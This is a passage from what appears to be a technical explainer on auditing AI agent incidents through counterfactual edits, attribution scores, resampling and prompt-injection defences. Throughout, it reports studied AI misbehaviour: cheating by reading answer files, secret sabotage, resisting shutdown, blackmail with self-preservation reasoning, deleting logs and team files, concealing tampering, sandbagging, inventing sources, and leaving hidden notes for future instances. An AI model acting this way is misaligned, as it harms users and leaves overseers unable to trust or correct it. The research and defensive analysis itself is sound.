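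An edit can also introduce a new cause of the behaviour being studied. Kimi K2 Thinking had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, and in 76.8% of runs it cheated by reading the file that contained the answer. To see whether the pressure of a formal test encouraged cheating, Aditya and Gerson presented the task as a casual game instead. Cheating fell to 56.5%, but the model more often reasoned as if the task were a hacking puzzle with a hidden trick. That probably encouraged some cheating, so the effect of the formal test may have been larger than the 20-point drop.

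For this reason, Aditya and Gerson recommend testing each explanation with several edits unlikely to share side effects. For the log file, an auditor who suspects the wording of the request could rewrite it, add a definition of "old runs", or move the log to a folder marked for permanent records. If all three edits lower the deletion rate, a single side effect is unlikely to explain the result.

### When the scene looks like a test

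Many models sometimes recognise that a scenario is artificial, and an edit may make this more or less likely. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 10% when it does. If it suspects a test in a tenth of the original runs, its overall rate of misbehaviour is 55%. If an edit makes the scenario less believable, so that the agent suspects a test in half of the runs, the rate falls to 35%. The auditor would see a drop of 20 percentage points even if the edit had no other effect.

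Aditya and Gerson distinguish between noticing that a scene seems artificial and working out what the test is meant to detect. Only a model that has worked out what the test is meant to detect can adjust its behaviour to pass. In the funding-email case, Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs, and the researchers left those runs out of their main analysis. The model behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a test.

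Such comparisons are often too small to be conclusive. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports 20 runs in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had a research job at a fictional AI project and had objected to the project's next experiment. The model secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible evaluation (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). The difference has a standard error of about 23 percentage points, so suspicion could have had a large effect in either direction. The runs also weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and a model can suspect a test without writing so.

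Suspicion can encourage bad behaviour as well as prevent it. In the Google DeepMind shutdown experiment, the idea that getting past the shutdown might be the real puzzle appeared in 89% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply with an advance instruction to allow shutdown. That figure covers only the failures, so it doesn't show how often the same idea appeared in runs where Gemini complied.

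A better approach is to edit the model's suspicion that it is being evaluated. In some runs but not others, Qi and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation. The announcement tended to reduce false records and the use of a tool that the prompt warned against, although the effects were weak. In another task, where the misbehaviour was underperforming, the announcement made it slightly worse, lowering scores on questions about hazardous knowledge relative to harmless ones. An explicit announcement may also affect a model differently from its own suspicion.

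Making the original scenario more realistic reduces the problem from the start. In *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya warn that test environments can be contrived in many ways and recommend ruling these out before investigating a motive.

### What the auditor must have kept

All of the above requires running the incident again. To do that, the auditor needs the full message history, including the system prompt and tool definitions, a copy of the files as they were when the agent acted, and access to the original model with the same settings. If part of the context is encrypted, as it can be in Codex, the auditor may be able to replay it but can't edit it selectively.

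Outside services are harder to restore. An agent may have read a web page that has since changed, or exchanged messages with a person who can't be asked to repeat the conversation. Replaying stored tool outputs works only until the agent does something new. If it searches for a different file after its input is edited, no stored output exists for that search. A language model can make up a plausible output, but any difference from what the real tool would have returned is an unplanned edit to the agent's input.

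The auditor should run the reconstructed incident before editing it. If the original agent deleted the log but the agent never does so in the reconstruction, the deletion may have been a rare outcome, or the reconstruction may lack an input that mattered. More runs can reveal a rare outcome, but they won't help if an input is missing.

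## Assigning an action to parts of the transcript

Counterfactual edits test explanations that an auditor has already thought of. But a long transcript can contain hundreds of sentences, and the one that influenced the action may look harmless. Several methods therefore score every part of a finished transcript for its influence on one chosen action. Most of them keep the original action and compute how probable the model makes it after a shortened transcript, rather than having the agent act again.

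### Revealing the transcript step by step

Qian and colleagues divide a transcript into components, such as a user message, a tool output or a piece of reasoning. They give the model the first component, then the first two, and so on. Each time they record the log-probability of a, the action the agent eventually took:

ψ_i = log p(a | C_1, …, C_i)

The temporal gain of component i is the change that it brings:

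g_i = ψ_i − ψ_{i−1}

With invented numbers, the log-file case might look like this:

| Component revealed | Log-probability of the delete command | Probability | Temporal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | −20.0 | 0.0000002% | – |
| Request to clean up | −15.0 | 0.00003% | 5.0 |
| Agent's command to list the files | −14.7 | 0.00004% | 0.3 |
| File listing | −3.0 | 5% | 11.7 |
| Reasoning that calls audit.log a leftover | −0.2 | 82% | 2.8 |

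The file listing has by far the largest gain, mainly because the delete command contains the name audit.log, which the model was very unlikely to produce before the listing showed it. That doesn't mean the listing gave the agent a reason to delete the file. The ranking also depends on the logarithm, which measures ratios of probabilities. The listing made the command more than 100,000 times as probable but only raised it to 5%. The reasoning then raised it to 82%, which counts as a smaller gain because it is only a 16-fold increase. An auditor who wants to know what turned the deletion from unlikely to likely should pick the reasoning.

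The second stage looks inside a component with a high gain and gives each sentence s two scores. Writing C for the transcript up to and including that component, they are:

Drop(s) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C)

The drop is large if the action becomes much less probable without the sentence. The hold is close to zero or positive if the sentence alone supports the action about as well as the whole transcript does. Suppose the action's log-probability is −3.0 with the full file listing, −14.0 without the line for audit.log, and −9.0 with that line alone. The drop is 11.0 and the hold is −6.0. Qian and colleagues rank sentences by the sum of the two, which is 5.0 here.

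The term log p(a | C) cancels in this sum:

Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C without s)

The combined score therefore compares the action's probability given the sentence alone with its probability given the rest of the transcript. It no longer depends on the action's probability given the agent's full transcript.

### Eight trajectories

The method is meant to explain an agent's actions even when nothing has gone wrong, as with the unrequested refund for a late parcel. The customer was probably pleased, so a tool that searches for errors would find nothing to explain, whereas attribution should point to the agent's memory. Qian and colleagues use this case only as an illustration and did not test it.

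One case they did test involves a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal, which had advised a user against buying an expensive gaming laptop. The user bought it anyway and reported a month later that it had helped to earn $800. When the user then asked about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the assistant recommended it. The report about the laptop had the highest gain, and the sentence about the $800 ranked first within it. This plausibly explains why the assistant stopped being frugal. A stronger test would be to remove the laptop story, resample, and count how often the assistant still recommends the chair.

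The evidence for the method is thin. It comes from eight trajectories (complete agent runs), all from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Qian and colleagues constructed seven of them and took the eighth from a public benchmark. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was among these in 93.75% of cases, against 81.25% for removing one sentence at a time. Those figures match 15 and 13 out of 16, so the advantage may come from only two cases. Agreement with human readers also shows only that the scores are plausible, since the readers didn't know what had caused the model's actions.

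### Larger tests

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested temporal gain on 1,349 trajectories and compared it with leave-one-out scoring, which removes one component from the full transcript and measures the drop. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the annotated cause first.

| Behaviour to explain | Temporal gain | Leave-one-out |
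|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task steps | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe actions | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusals | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Even the 62.1% is inflated by easy cases. In 117 of the 409 ordinary cases, only the system prompt and the user's instruction came before the action, and both methods got all of these right. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found the cause 85% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but only 37% of the time when something stood in between. The labels came partly from a language model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some trajectories have other plausible explanations.

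Different aspects of a single action can also have different sources. In an example from *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026), an airline's agent cancels a reservation. The decision to cancel comes from the airline's policy and the user's confirmation, but the reservation number comes from the user's first message. A method that scores the whole command mixes these sources, as temporal gain did with the name audit.log.

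Liu and colleagues therefore start from the auditor's question. They compare the real action with an alternative that lacks the aspect being asked about, such as proceeding without that reservation number. They then calculate how sensitive the choice between the two is to each part of the transcript, and give extra weight to parts whose wording relates to the question. On 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1 agents, a system that combines three small models found the annotated source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the transcript and answering directly, found it 60.4% of the time. Temporal gain found it between 0.1% and 25.9% of the time, depending on which model computed the scores, but it was at a disadvantage because it doesn't use the question.

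The scores came from small stand-in models because outsiders can't compute the necessary quantities for GPT-4.1. This calls for some caution, because *AttriBoT* (2024), which introduced techniques for reducing the computation leave-one-out requires, found that smaller stand-ins gave less faithful attributions. But when Liu and colleagues analysed transcripts from an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, two models from another family located the annotated sources better than Qwen3.5-9B itself, even though they often chose different actions. This suggests that a high score on the benchmark partly reflects finding text that would justify an action, whether or not that text influenced the model that took it.

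### Many random deletions

Much of this work builds on *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which draws the same distinction between sources that support a statement (corroborative) and sources that led the model to make it (contributive). If a model misreads a sentence and states something false as a result, that sentence is contributive but not corroborative.

To find contributive sources, ContextCite deletes many sentences at once:

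1. It picks a random subset of the sentences to keep and deletes the rest.
2. It computes the probability of the original response given what remains.
3. It repeats this with other random subsets.
4. It fits the same kind of linear log-odds model as for randomly chosen edits, with one weight for each sentence.

The weight is the sentence's score. In one example, the context had 98 sentences and ContextCite used only 32 random deletions. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 observations, so ContextCite uses the lasso, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common when models summarised articles or answered questions about them. In the example, two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect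 of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

### Sharing credit between sentences

The effects of separate sentences don't always add up. Suppose a transcript contains two sentences, A and B, and the action has a probability of 2% without either. In one case, A says that audit.log is obsolete and B repeats it, so either sentence is enough to raise the probability to 80%. In another, A says that all files from March are obsolete and B says that audit.log is from March, so the probability reaches 80% only with both.

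Leave-one-out fails in both cases. When two sentences are redundant, both score zero, because removing one has no effect while the other remains. This happened with the country and the misrepresentation cue in the funding email. When both sentences are necessary, each gets credit for all 78 percentage points.

Shapley values avoid this double counting. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a rule for dividing the winnings of a group whose members contribute jointly. The rule adds the members one at a time, records how much each one increases the total, and averages over every possible order. For n parts, the share of part i is:

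φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of parts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the probability of the action when only those parts are present. The shares always add up to the total effect. Temporal gain also adds parts one at a time, but only in the order they appeared.

| Score, in percentage points | Either sentence is enough | Both are needed |
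|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 78, B: 78 |
| Temporal gain, with A first | A: 78, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 78 |
| Shapley value | A: 39, B: 39 | A: 39, B: 39 |

The Shapley values are identical in the two cases, although an auditor would need to respond differently. If the deletion requires both sentences, correcting one prevents it, but if either is enough, the auditor has to correct both. A linear fit to all four combinations, without the lasso penalty, also gives 39 for each sentence. But its predictions are off by about 20 points for every combination, so checking the fit would reveal a problem.

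An auditor can distinguish redundant sentences from jointly necessary ones by reading the drop and hold scores separately. Both scores are zero for redundant sentences, while jointly necessary sentences have a large positive drop and an equally large negative hold. Qian and colleagues add the two scores, which gives zero in both cases, so the sum can't distinguish them.

Shapley values also require a lot of computation. Twenty components have more than a million subsets, so researchers estimate the values from a sample or use other approximations.

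Agents' transcripts are often redundant because agents repeat what they have read. This may be why leave-one-out did badly on ordinary task steps in Chen and colleagues' tests. By the time the agent acts, later steps may already contain the substance of the user's request, so removing the request changes little. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues' system failed to find where a value such as a postcode came from, it had picked a later repetition of the value in 73% of cases.

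### Text the model never normally sees

Deleting part of a transcript can leave text that no real run would produce, such as a command without its output or an answer to a missing question. The model's probabilities for such text may be a poor guide to how it behaves on complete transcripts. Temporal gain has the same problem, because it measures how probable a delete command is straight after the system prompt, before any user message.

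Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *MELON* when they deleted the user's request from agents' transcripts. Given only tool outputs, a model might treat them as examples to imitate and make arbitrary new tool calls, so the researchers replaced the request with a neutral one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a similar option for ContextCite, replacing deleted text with a placeholder. A replacement makes the input more natural but, like any edit, can have side effects.

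### Hiding the user's request

MELON defends against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. Before the agent carries out a tool call, MELON runs the model again with the same tool outputs but a neutral request to summarise them and carry out any instructions they contain. This is called masked re-execution. If the masked run has made a similar tool call, MELON attributes the action to the tool outputs and stops the agent.

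Across four kinds of attack on GPT-4o, this defence reduced the attackers' success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also raised false alarms on 9.28% of harmless tasks. In every false alarm, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from elsewhere, for example to do everything on an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that such requests are real security risks. The agent's action in these cases depends on both the request and the page, so a test that must choose one will give a misleading attribution.

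*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the test. It keeps the user's request and rewrites the tool outputs to weaken any instructions, for example by turning "you should send the report" into a statement that the text says the report should be sent. It also keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed, so that the two runs don't differ for unrelated reasons. If the agent then proposes neither the same call nor one that serves the user's task equally well, AttriGuard blocks the original call.

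MELON's masked re-execution tests whether the tool outputs are enough to produce the action without the user's request, much like a hold score. AttriGuard tests whether the action depends on the instructions in the tool outputs, much like a drop score. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill that also says "pay this now". Either instruction may be enough to produce the payment, so MELON could flag it while AttriGuard should allow it.

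He and colleagues also compared the defences on the same attacks. AttriGuard reduced the success rate to 0% on both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B. MELON reduced it to 0.26% on Gemini, but only from 15.48% to 10.46% on Llama. Zhu and colleagues had reported 1.27% for the same Llama model, with a partly different set of attacks. Attackers who adapt their text to the defence get past MELON much more often.

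*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-out scores to compare how much the user's request and each tool output influence the agent's actions. In normal runs, the request has the most influence on consequential actions such as sending a message, whereas in hijacked runs the planted text does. The paper doesn't treat a low score for the request as enough to indicate an attack, because a confused agent may also depend little on the request.

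*AgentSentry* (2026) combines both changes in four replays, pairing either the original or the masked request with either the original or the cleaned tool output. If the action appears with the original tool output but not the cleaned one, whichever request is used, the tool output is the likely cause. If it appears only when both the request and the tool output are original, it depends on their combination. If it appears in all four replays, neither explains it, and the auditor has to look at the rest of the context or at the model.

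### Why the scores always point to an input

A high score for part of a transcript doesn't show that the model would have behaved differently after reading something else. Suppose a model deletes old logs after almost any request that mentions disk space. In the log-file case, the request would still have a temporal gain of about 5, because the method compares it with no request at all, not with the many other requests that would have led to the same deletion.

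The weights never change, so they can receive none of the credit, as in a variance partition of a single model. The temporal gains must add up to the rise in log-probability from the first component to the last, so if the action became more probable, at least one component must have a positive gain.

Leave-one-out and ContextCite can, in principle, give every part a score near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say this is the right result when a model answers from knowledge it gained in training. Such scores are less likely with agents, because their commands usually contain file names, addresses or amounts that only the transcript could have supplied. Even when all the scores are tiny, a ranking still puts one part first. The benchmarks by Chen and Liu don't test for this problem, because every case has exactly one annotated source in the transcript.

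One of the eight trajectories from Qian and colleagues shows how this can mislead. A user described a report's main findings and asked the agent to find the report and write a training manual based on it. The agent found nothing, but claimed to have used "alternative sources" and wrote the manual anyway. The user's prompt had the highest score, which correctly shows where the manual's contents came from. But the score doesn't explain why the agent invented sources instead of admitting that it couldn't find the report. Another model might have admitted this after the same prompt and failed searches.

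## When the agent's own earlier output drives its next action

Once an agent has written "audit.log is a leftover", that sentence becomes part of its input. The file listing, too, reached the agent only because the agent requested it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes a run as one long sequence in which text from the model alternates with text from the environment.

To explain an agent's action, an auditor can find the points in the sequence where that action became more or less likely. Classifying the agent's earlier output as "input" or "model" explains little.

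### Following the action rate through a run

Let Y be 1 if the agent takes the action at some point in a run and 0 if it never does. Divide the run into pieces, each of which is either a tool output or a stretch of the agent's own text, and let H_t be the transcript after t pieces. Then define:

p(t) = P(Y = 1 | H_t)

This is the action rate an auditor would find by resampling from that point. (Temporal gain also follows a probability through the transcript, but it concerns one exact command coming next, whereas p(t) covers everything the agent might still do.) At the start, p(0) is the overall action rate. At the end, p(T) equals Y, because the agent has either acted or not. The changes in between, d_t = p(t) − p(t−1), add up to the whole distance:

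Y − p(0) = d_1 + d_2 + … + d_T

If p(t−1) is 0.4, the values of p(t) that could follow must average 0.4, so d_t has a mean of zero whatever the transcript contains so far. Now square both sides and average over runs. The left side becomes the variance of Y. The right side becomes the squared changes plus products of changes at different steps, such as d_2 × d_5. By the time piece 5 arrives, d_2 already has its value and d_5 still averages zero, so these products average zero as well. That leaves:

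Var(Y) = p(0)(1 − p(0)) = E[d_1²] + E[d_2²] + … + E[d_T²]

This decomposition applies the law of total variance one step at a time. Each term belongs either to a tool output or to the agent's own text, so the auditor can sum the two groups separately.

Suppose a tool returns an error in half of all runs. The agent deletes a file with probability 0.6 after an error and 0.2 otherwise.

| | Before the tool output | After the tool output | End of the run |
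|---|---|---|---|
| Error | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 1 or 0 |
| No error | p = 0.4 | p = 0.2 | p = 1 or 0 |

The overall rate is 0.4, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The tool output moves p(t) up or down by 0.2, which contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The remaining variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 after an error and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 otherwise, an average of 0.20. The agent's own text accounts for this 0.20, or 83% of the total.

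The 83% measures when the outcome was settled, not the model's share of the blame. In most cases the outcome was still open when the tool output arrived, and the agent's later text decided it. An agent with the goal of deleting files and an agent with almost no preference between two sensible options would both give 0.20 if each had rates of 0.6 and 0.2.

The 0.04 is just as easy to misread. If the tool returned an error every time, p(t) would be 0.6 from the start and the tool output would contribute nothing, even though errors triple the action rate. If the agent instead picked at random between a command that always fails and one that always works, p(t) would change as soon as the agent wrote the command, before the tool returned anything, and the whole 0.24 would be attributed to the agent's text. To test whether the error message matters, the auditor has to edit the message and keep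 the command the same.

### What measured curves look like

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured curves of this kind for coding agents, using success at the task instead of a harmful action. They took runs in which an agent had failed to fix a software bug, rebuilt the machine's state after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. For one of their two agents, they ran an average of 331 continuations for each of 47 failed runs. They could not replay about a quarter of the runs they tried, because the commands in those runs printed values that changed each time.

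Four language models also read the transcripts and marked the first mistake in each. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. Some estimates used as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step, so they could easily miss small drops, but only 4 of the 95 distinct steps tested showed a drop of 20 percentage points or more. A step that looks like the mistake to a reader is therefore often not where the agent lost its chance of success.

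On many tasks, the outcome varies little between runs, so there is little variance to attribute to either the input or the agent's earlier output. The agent solved 77 of the 150 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. *Divergent Paths* (2026) resampled only the final diagnosis in simulated medical consultations to test how much the earlier transcript left undecided. The transcript mostly settled the diagnosis, but for weaker models the last step was close to a coin flip in a substantial minority of runs.

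A single paragraph of a model's own reasoning can also strongly affect what it does next. In the secret-number task, where a model can cheat by reading the file with the answer, Aditya and Gerson found that Kimi K2.5 cheated in only 6 of 99 runs. When they kept just the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those six runs and resampled from there, the model cheated in 25 of 29 runs. The paragraph restates the puzzle and its rules and never mentions cheating. Openings with such a strong effect must be rare, because if more than about 7% of runs began with one, the overall cheating rate would exceed 6%.

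*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes an error that auditors can make with resampling. In a simple invented system, an irrelevant choice comes first and a decisive document search second, and the run ends with a score of 1. Resampling from just before either step gives an average score of 0.5, because rerunning the irrelevant choice also reruns the search. Both steps therefore appear to be worth 0.5. Auditors can avoid this error by comparing the expected score just before and just after each step. It stays at 0.5 across the irrelevant choice and rises to 0.95 after the search.

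Mahale raises another problem that neighbouring points don't help with. If a model makes the same choice every time, resampling that choice has an effect of zero, however important the choice is. Changes in p(t) therefore miss a tendency that is always active, just as a variance partition does.

### Resampling a sentence of reasoning

The same approach works within a chain of thought. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the importance of a sentence as follows:

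1. They kept the reasoning up to and including the sentence, and let the model finish 100 times.
2. They removed the sentence and let the model write a new one and finish, again 100 times.
3. From the second set, they kept only the runs in which the new sentence had a clearly different meaning.
4. They compared the final answers in the two sets.

For the comparison they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

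D(P‖Q) = Σ_a P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

P(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a without the sentence, and Q(a) is the share with it.

Bogdan and colleagues tested a small DeepSeek reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that it solved only some of the time. Measured by resampling, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, had found calculations more important. A calculation can supply the answer and still have little influence under resampling, because an earlier plan had already made that calculation almost certain to occur.

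In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to test self-preservation as a motive for blackmail. They gave four open-weight reasoning models a version of the blackmail scenario and collected 20 chains of thought ending in blackmail from each model. Some sentences in these chains expressed self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

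Removing a sentence once isn't enough, because the model may write the same thought a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the thought stayed out of the rest of the chain. Self-preservation was the easiest kind of content to remove, taking about one to four attempts. Removing it changed the outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of two to four percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

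This is evidence against the idea that the models blackmailed people because writing about their survival had led them to value it, but weaker evidence about whether they valued it at all. Macar and colleagues call it a null finding and point out that a model's internal representations may not match its text. The prompt also told the models to reflect on their situation and goals, much like the instruction that sharply raised Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate. Resampling a sentence leaves that instruction in the context and any motive in the weights, so the experiment shows only that writing the thought down added little to the influence they already had.

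### Influences the model does not mention

A chain of thought is unfaithful if it leaves out something that affected the answer. Macar and colleagues studied this by adding a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model noticeably more likely to give that answer. For each one, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

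Macar and colleagues then copied the beginning of the chain of thought into a prompt without the hint, resampled, and repeated this with progressively longer portions. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and this rate usually rose without a jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait", which models often use to begin a correction, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. They describe this as nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly changes many small decisions about which facts to recall and when to go back.

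Sentence resampling can therefore give every sentence a low score even when the chain as a whole is heavily biased. Dividing the variance doesn't capture the hint's effect, because the hint was in the context before the first step. The starting value p(0) already includes that effect, and the method attributes all later movement to the agent's own text. To measure the hint's influence, an auditor has to compare p(0) with and without the hint.

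Even unfaithful reasoning text, which doesn't disclose what influenced a decision, can carry much of that influence. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name. The kinds of sentence in its reasoning statistically accounted for, on average, 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black female and White male names. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such reasoning, so an auditor who looked for openly stated bias would probably find none.

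### Sentences the model wrote and sentences written for it

A researcher can also insert a thought rather than remove one. Macar and colleagues added sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives to chains of thought that were leading toward blackmail. Sentences they wrote by hand, or copied from other models or another run of the same model, had little effect on the outcome. They also had the model continue many times from the same point and picked a continuation that expressed the intended thought. These resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some kinds of thought they eliminated blackmail.

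One reason is that a hand-written sentence may not fit the argument around it, so the model ignores or corrects it. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of hand-written sentences had no visible effect on the reasoning that followed, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. Resampled sentences may also contain more than the intended thought. A model that begins to doubt its plan might name a specific alternative in the same sentence, and that alternative, rather than the doubt, could prevent the blackmail. Finally, resampling estimates what happens in runs where the model comes to doubt the plan on its own, while a hand-written edit tests what happens when someone else inserts the doubt.

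Models can sometimes tell their own earlier output from text that someone else inserted. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they prefer independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text in which the model appeared to favour the option it normally rejects. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases with inserted reasoning. When the researchers asked whether it had written the text, it correctly denied writing 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were placed, and never denied writing its own text. In about a quarter of the cases with inserted reasoning, it returned to its usual preference but still claimed to have written the inserted text.

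An auditor therefore can't rely on the model to report that an edit has failed. Imitating the model's style more closely may not help much either, because Wang and colleagues found that whether a model resisted an insertion depended mainly on how far the content departed from its preferences. Style mainly affected whether the model recognised the insertion.

### Consistency with an invented past

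DeepSeek R1 sometimes does the opposite and acts on an account of its past that researchers made up. Aditya and Gerson asked the model to complete a simple mathematics evaluation and report anything suspicious. Its files included a note in which a supposed previous instance of the same model claimed to have made the questions too easy, so that nobody could accurately assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 reported nothing suspicious in 46.9% of runs, compared with 7.4% when the tamperer in the note was a whistleblowing developer instead. For other models, this change at most halved the rate.

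Under the definitions used here, the note is external input, because the researchers wrote it. R1 treated it as its own earlier output, often reasoning that it was the same model and should be consistent with what the previous instance had done. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in the two versions (12.2% and 16.6%), which counts against another explanation Aditya and Gerson considered, that R1 found a note from itself more believable.

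Resampling the reasoning to keep out sentences about the previous instance's identity also lowered the deception rate, from 46.9% to 33.0%, about a third of the drop produced by changing the note's author. The rest of the effect may not depend on such sentences, or the filter may have missed some of them.

R1 didn't always act consistently with the previous instance. When that instance had tampered with the test for fun, R1 concealed it in only 1 of 86 runs, so concealment depended on the reason for the tampering as well as on who had done it. The note also ended with "I hope you understand why I did this", and deception fell considerably when the researchers removed that line, so R1 may partly have been responding to an implied request. Aditya and Gerson acknowledge that they haven't established exactly what consistency means for the model.

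Explicitly asking a model to be consistent with earlier actions can greatly change what it does next. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave 17 models 100 scenarios, each with a history of three harmful actions and a choice of what to do next. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful action. When the researcher added one sentence requiring behaviour consistent with the history, these four models chose a harmful action in 91% to 98% of scenarios. With the same sentence and a harmless history, no model chose a harmful action in more than 8% of scenarios.

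This is a strong interaction between history and instruction, but it isn't good evidence of a spontaneous tendency to be consistent, because after three harmful actions, an order to stay consistent is close to an order to cause harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is a more worrying case, since it chose a harmful action in 76% of scenarios even with the neutral prompt. But without a matching test of the neutral prompt after a harmless history, that figure doesn't show how much the history contributed.

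### Notes that outlast the session

An agent's text can affect its behaviour long after the session in which it was written. Das, Tay and colleagues tested this with pairs of sessions in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026). In one scenario, the first agent's system prompt leads it to regard a team's wiki folder as a security risk, but the agent has no permission to delete files, so it writes a note to its memory. A second agent, with a neutral system prompt, later receives an unrelated request to commit some code. It reads the note, finds that it has permission to delete files, and deletes the only copy of the team's operating instructions.

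Across 20 scenarios and ten models, the second agent carried out the first one's goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal, and in 18% when it described only values and beliefs. The rate was zero when both agents had neutral prompts, so the second session alone didn't produce the harmful action.

Removing the memory tool did not completely stop the goal from reaching later agents. Agents wrote the goal to ordinary files in 74% of first sessions, and a later agent found the file and acted on it in 11% of runs, compared with 71% for the same combinations of model and scenario with the memory tool. The notes could also remain effective when Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the second. In five of the eight cases where these sessions added a lot of other text to the memory, the harmful action remained almost as frequent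 as before, whereas reminders about scope lost their effect in the real incidents that Anthropic investigated. In one of the other cases, an agent in an intervening session judged the note malicious and added a warning to the memory.

These rates don't show how often agents would do this unprompted, because Das and colleagues created the misaligned agents with system prompts and used an automated search to find prompts that worked. But they also cite reports of similar behaviour outside their experiment. An early version of Claude Opus 4 left hidden notes for future instances, and OpenAI models wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries that replace a long conversation, including instructions to conceal mistakes.

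Another agent running the same model wrote the note because of a system prompt that is absent from the session in which the wiki was deleted. An auditor who examined only that later session would find the note in the starting context. Editing the note would stop the deletion, so the auditor could reasonably conclude that an input was responsible. To trace the cause back to the system prompt, the auditor needs a record of which session wrote each note and has to resample from that session as well.

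## Testing for dispositions by removing the task or changing the model

Resampling and counterfactual edits start from an incident, so they mostly show which parts of one context mattered. To learn what the model contributes, researchers can remove the task and observe what the model does with almost no input. They can also give several models the same input and compare the results.

### Agents without a task

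Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models as agents and told them in the system prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each agent could save notes to a memory and message a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. Each time the model finished a response, the harness started it again with the whole history, and a run ended after ten cycles. Szeider ran each model three times and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

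Some agents gave themselves a project. In one run, o3 invented a search algorithm modelled on ants that mark bad routes as well as good ones, wrote a simulation it couldn't run, and checked the code for bugs. Other agents experimented on themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro incorrectly predicted what it would do first in its next cycle. The rest wrote philosophy about their own nature. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, took the puzzle of whether a ship stays the same ship when every plank is replaced and applied it to itself.

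| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Szeider describes the models that followed one pattern in all three runs as deterministic. Three runs can't establish that, since a model that follows a pattern only 37% of the time has a 5% chance of showing it three times in a row. The runs also began from identical text at a temperature between 0 and 0.2, so they would tend to start alike, and each cycle then built on the one before. The agreement shows that a model responds consistently to this particular prompt, but not what it would do after a different one.

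### How much input remains

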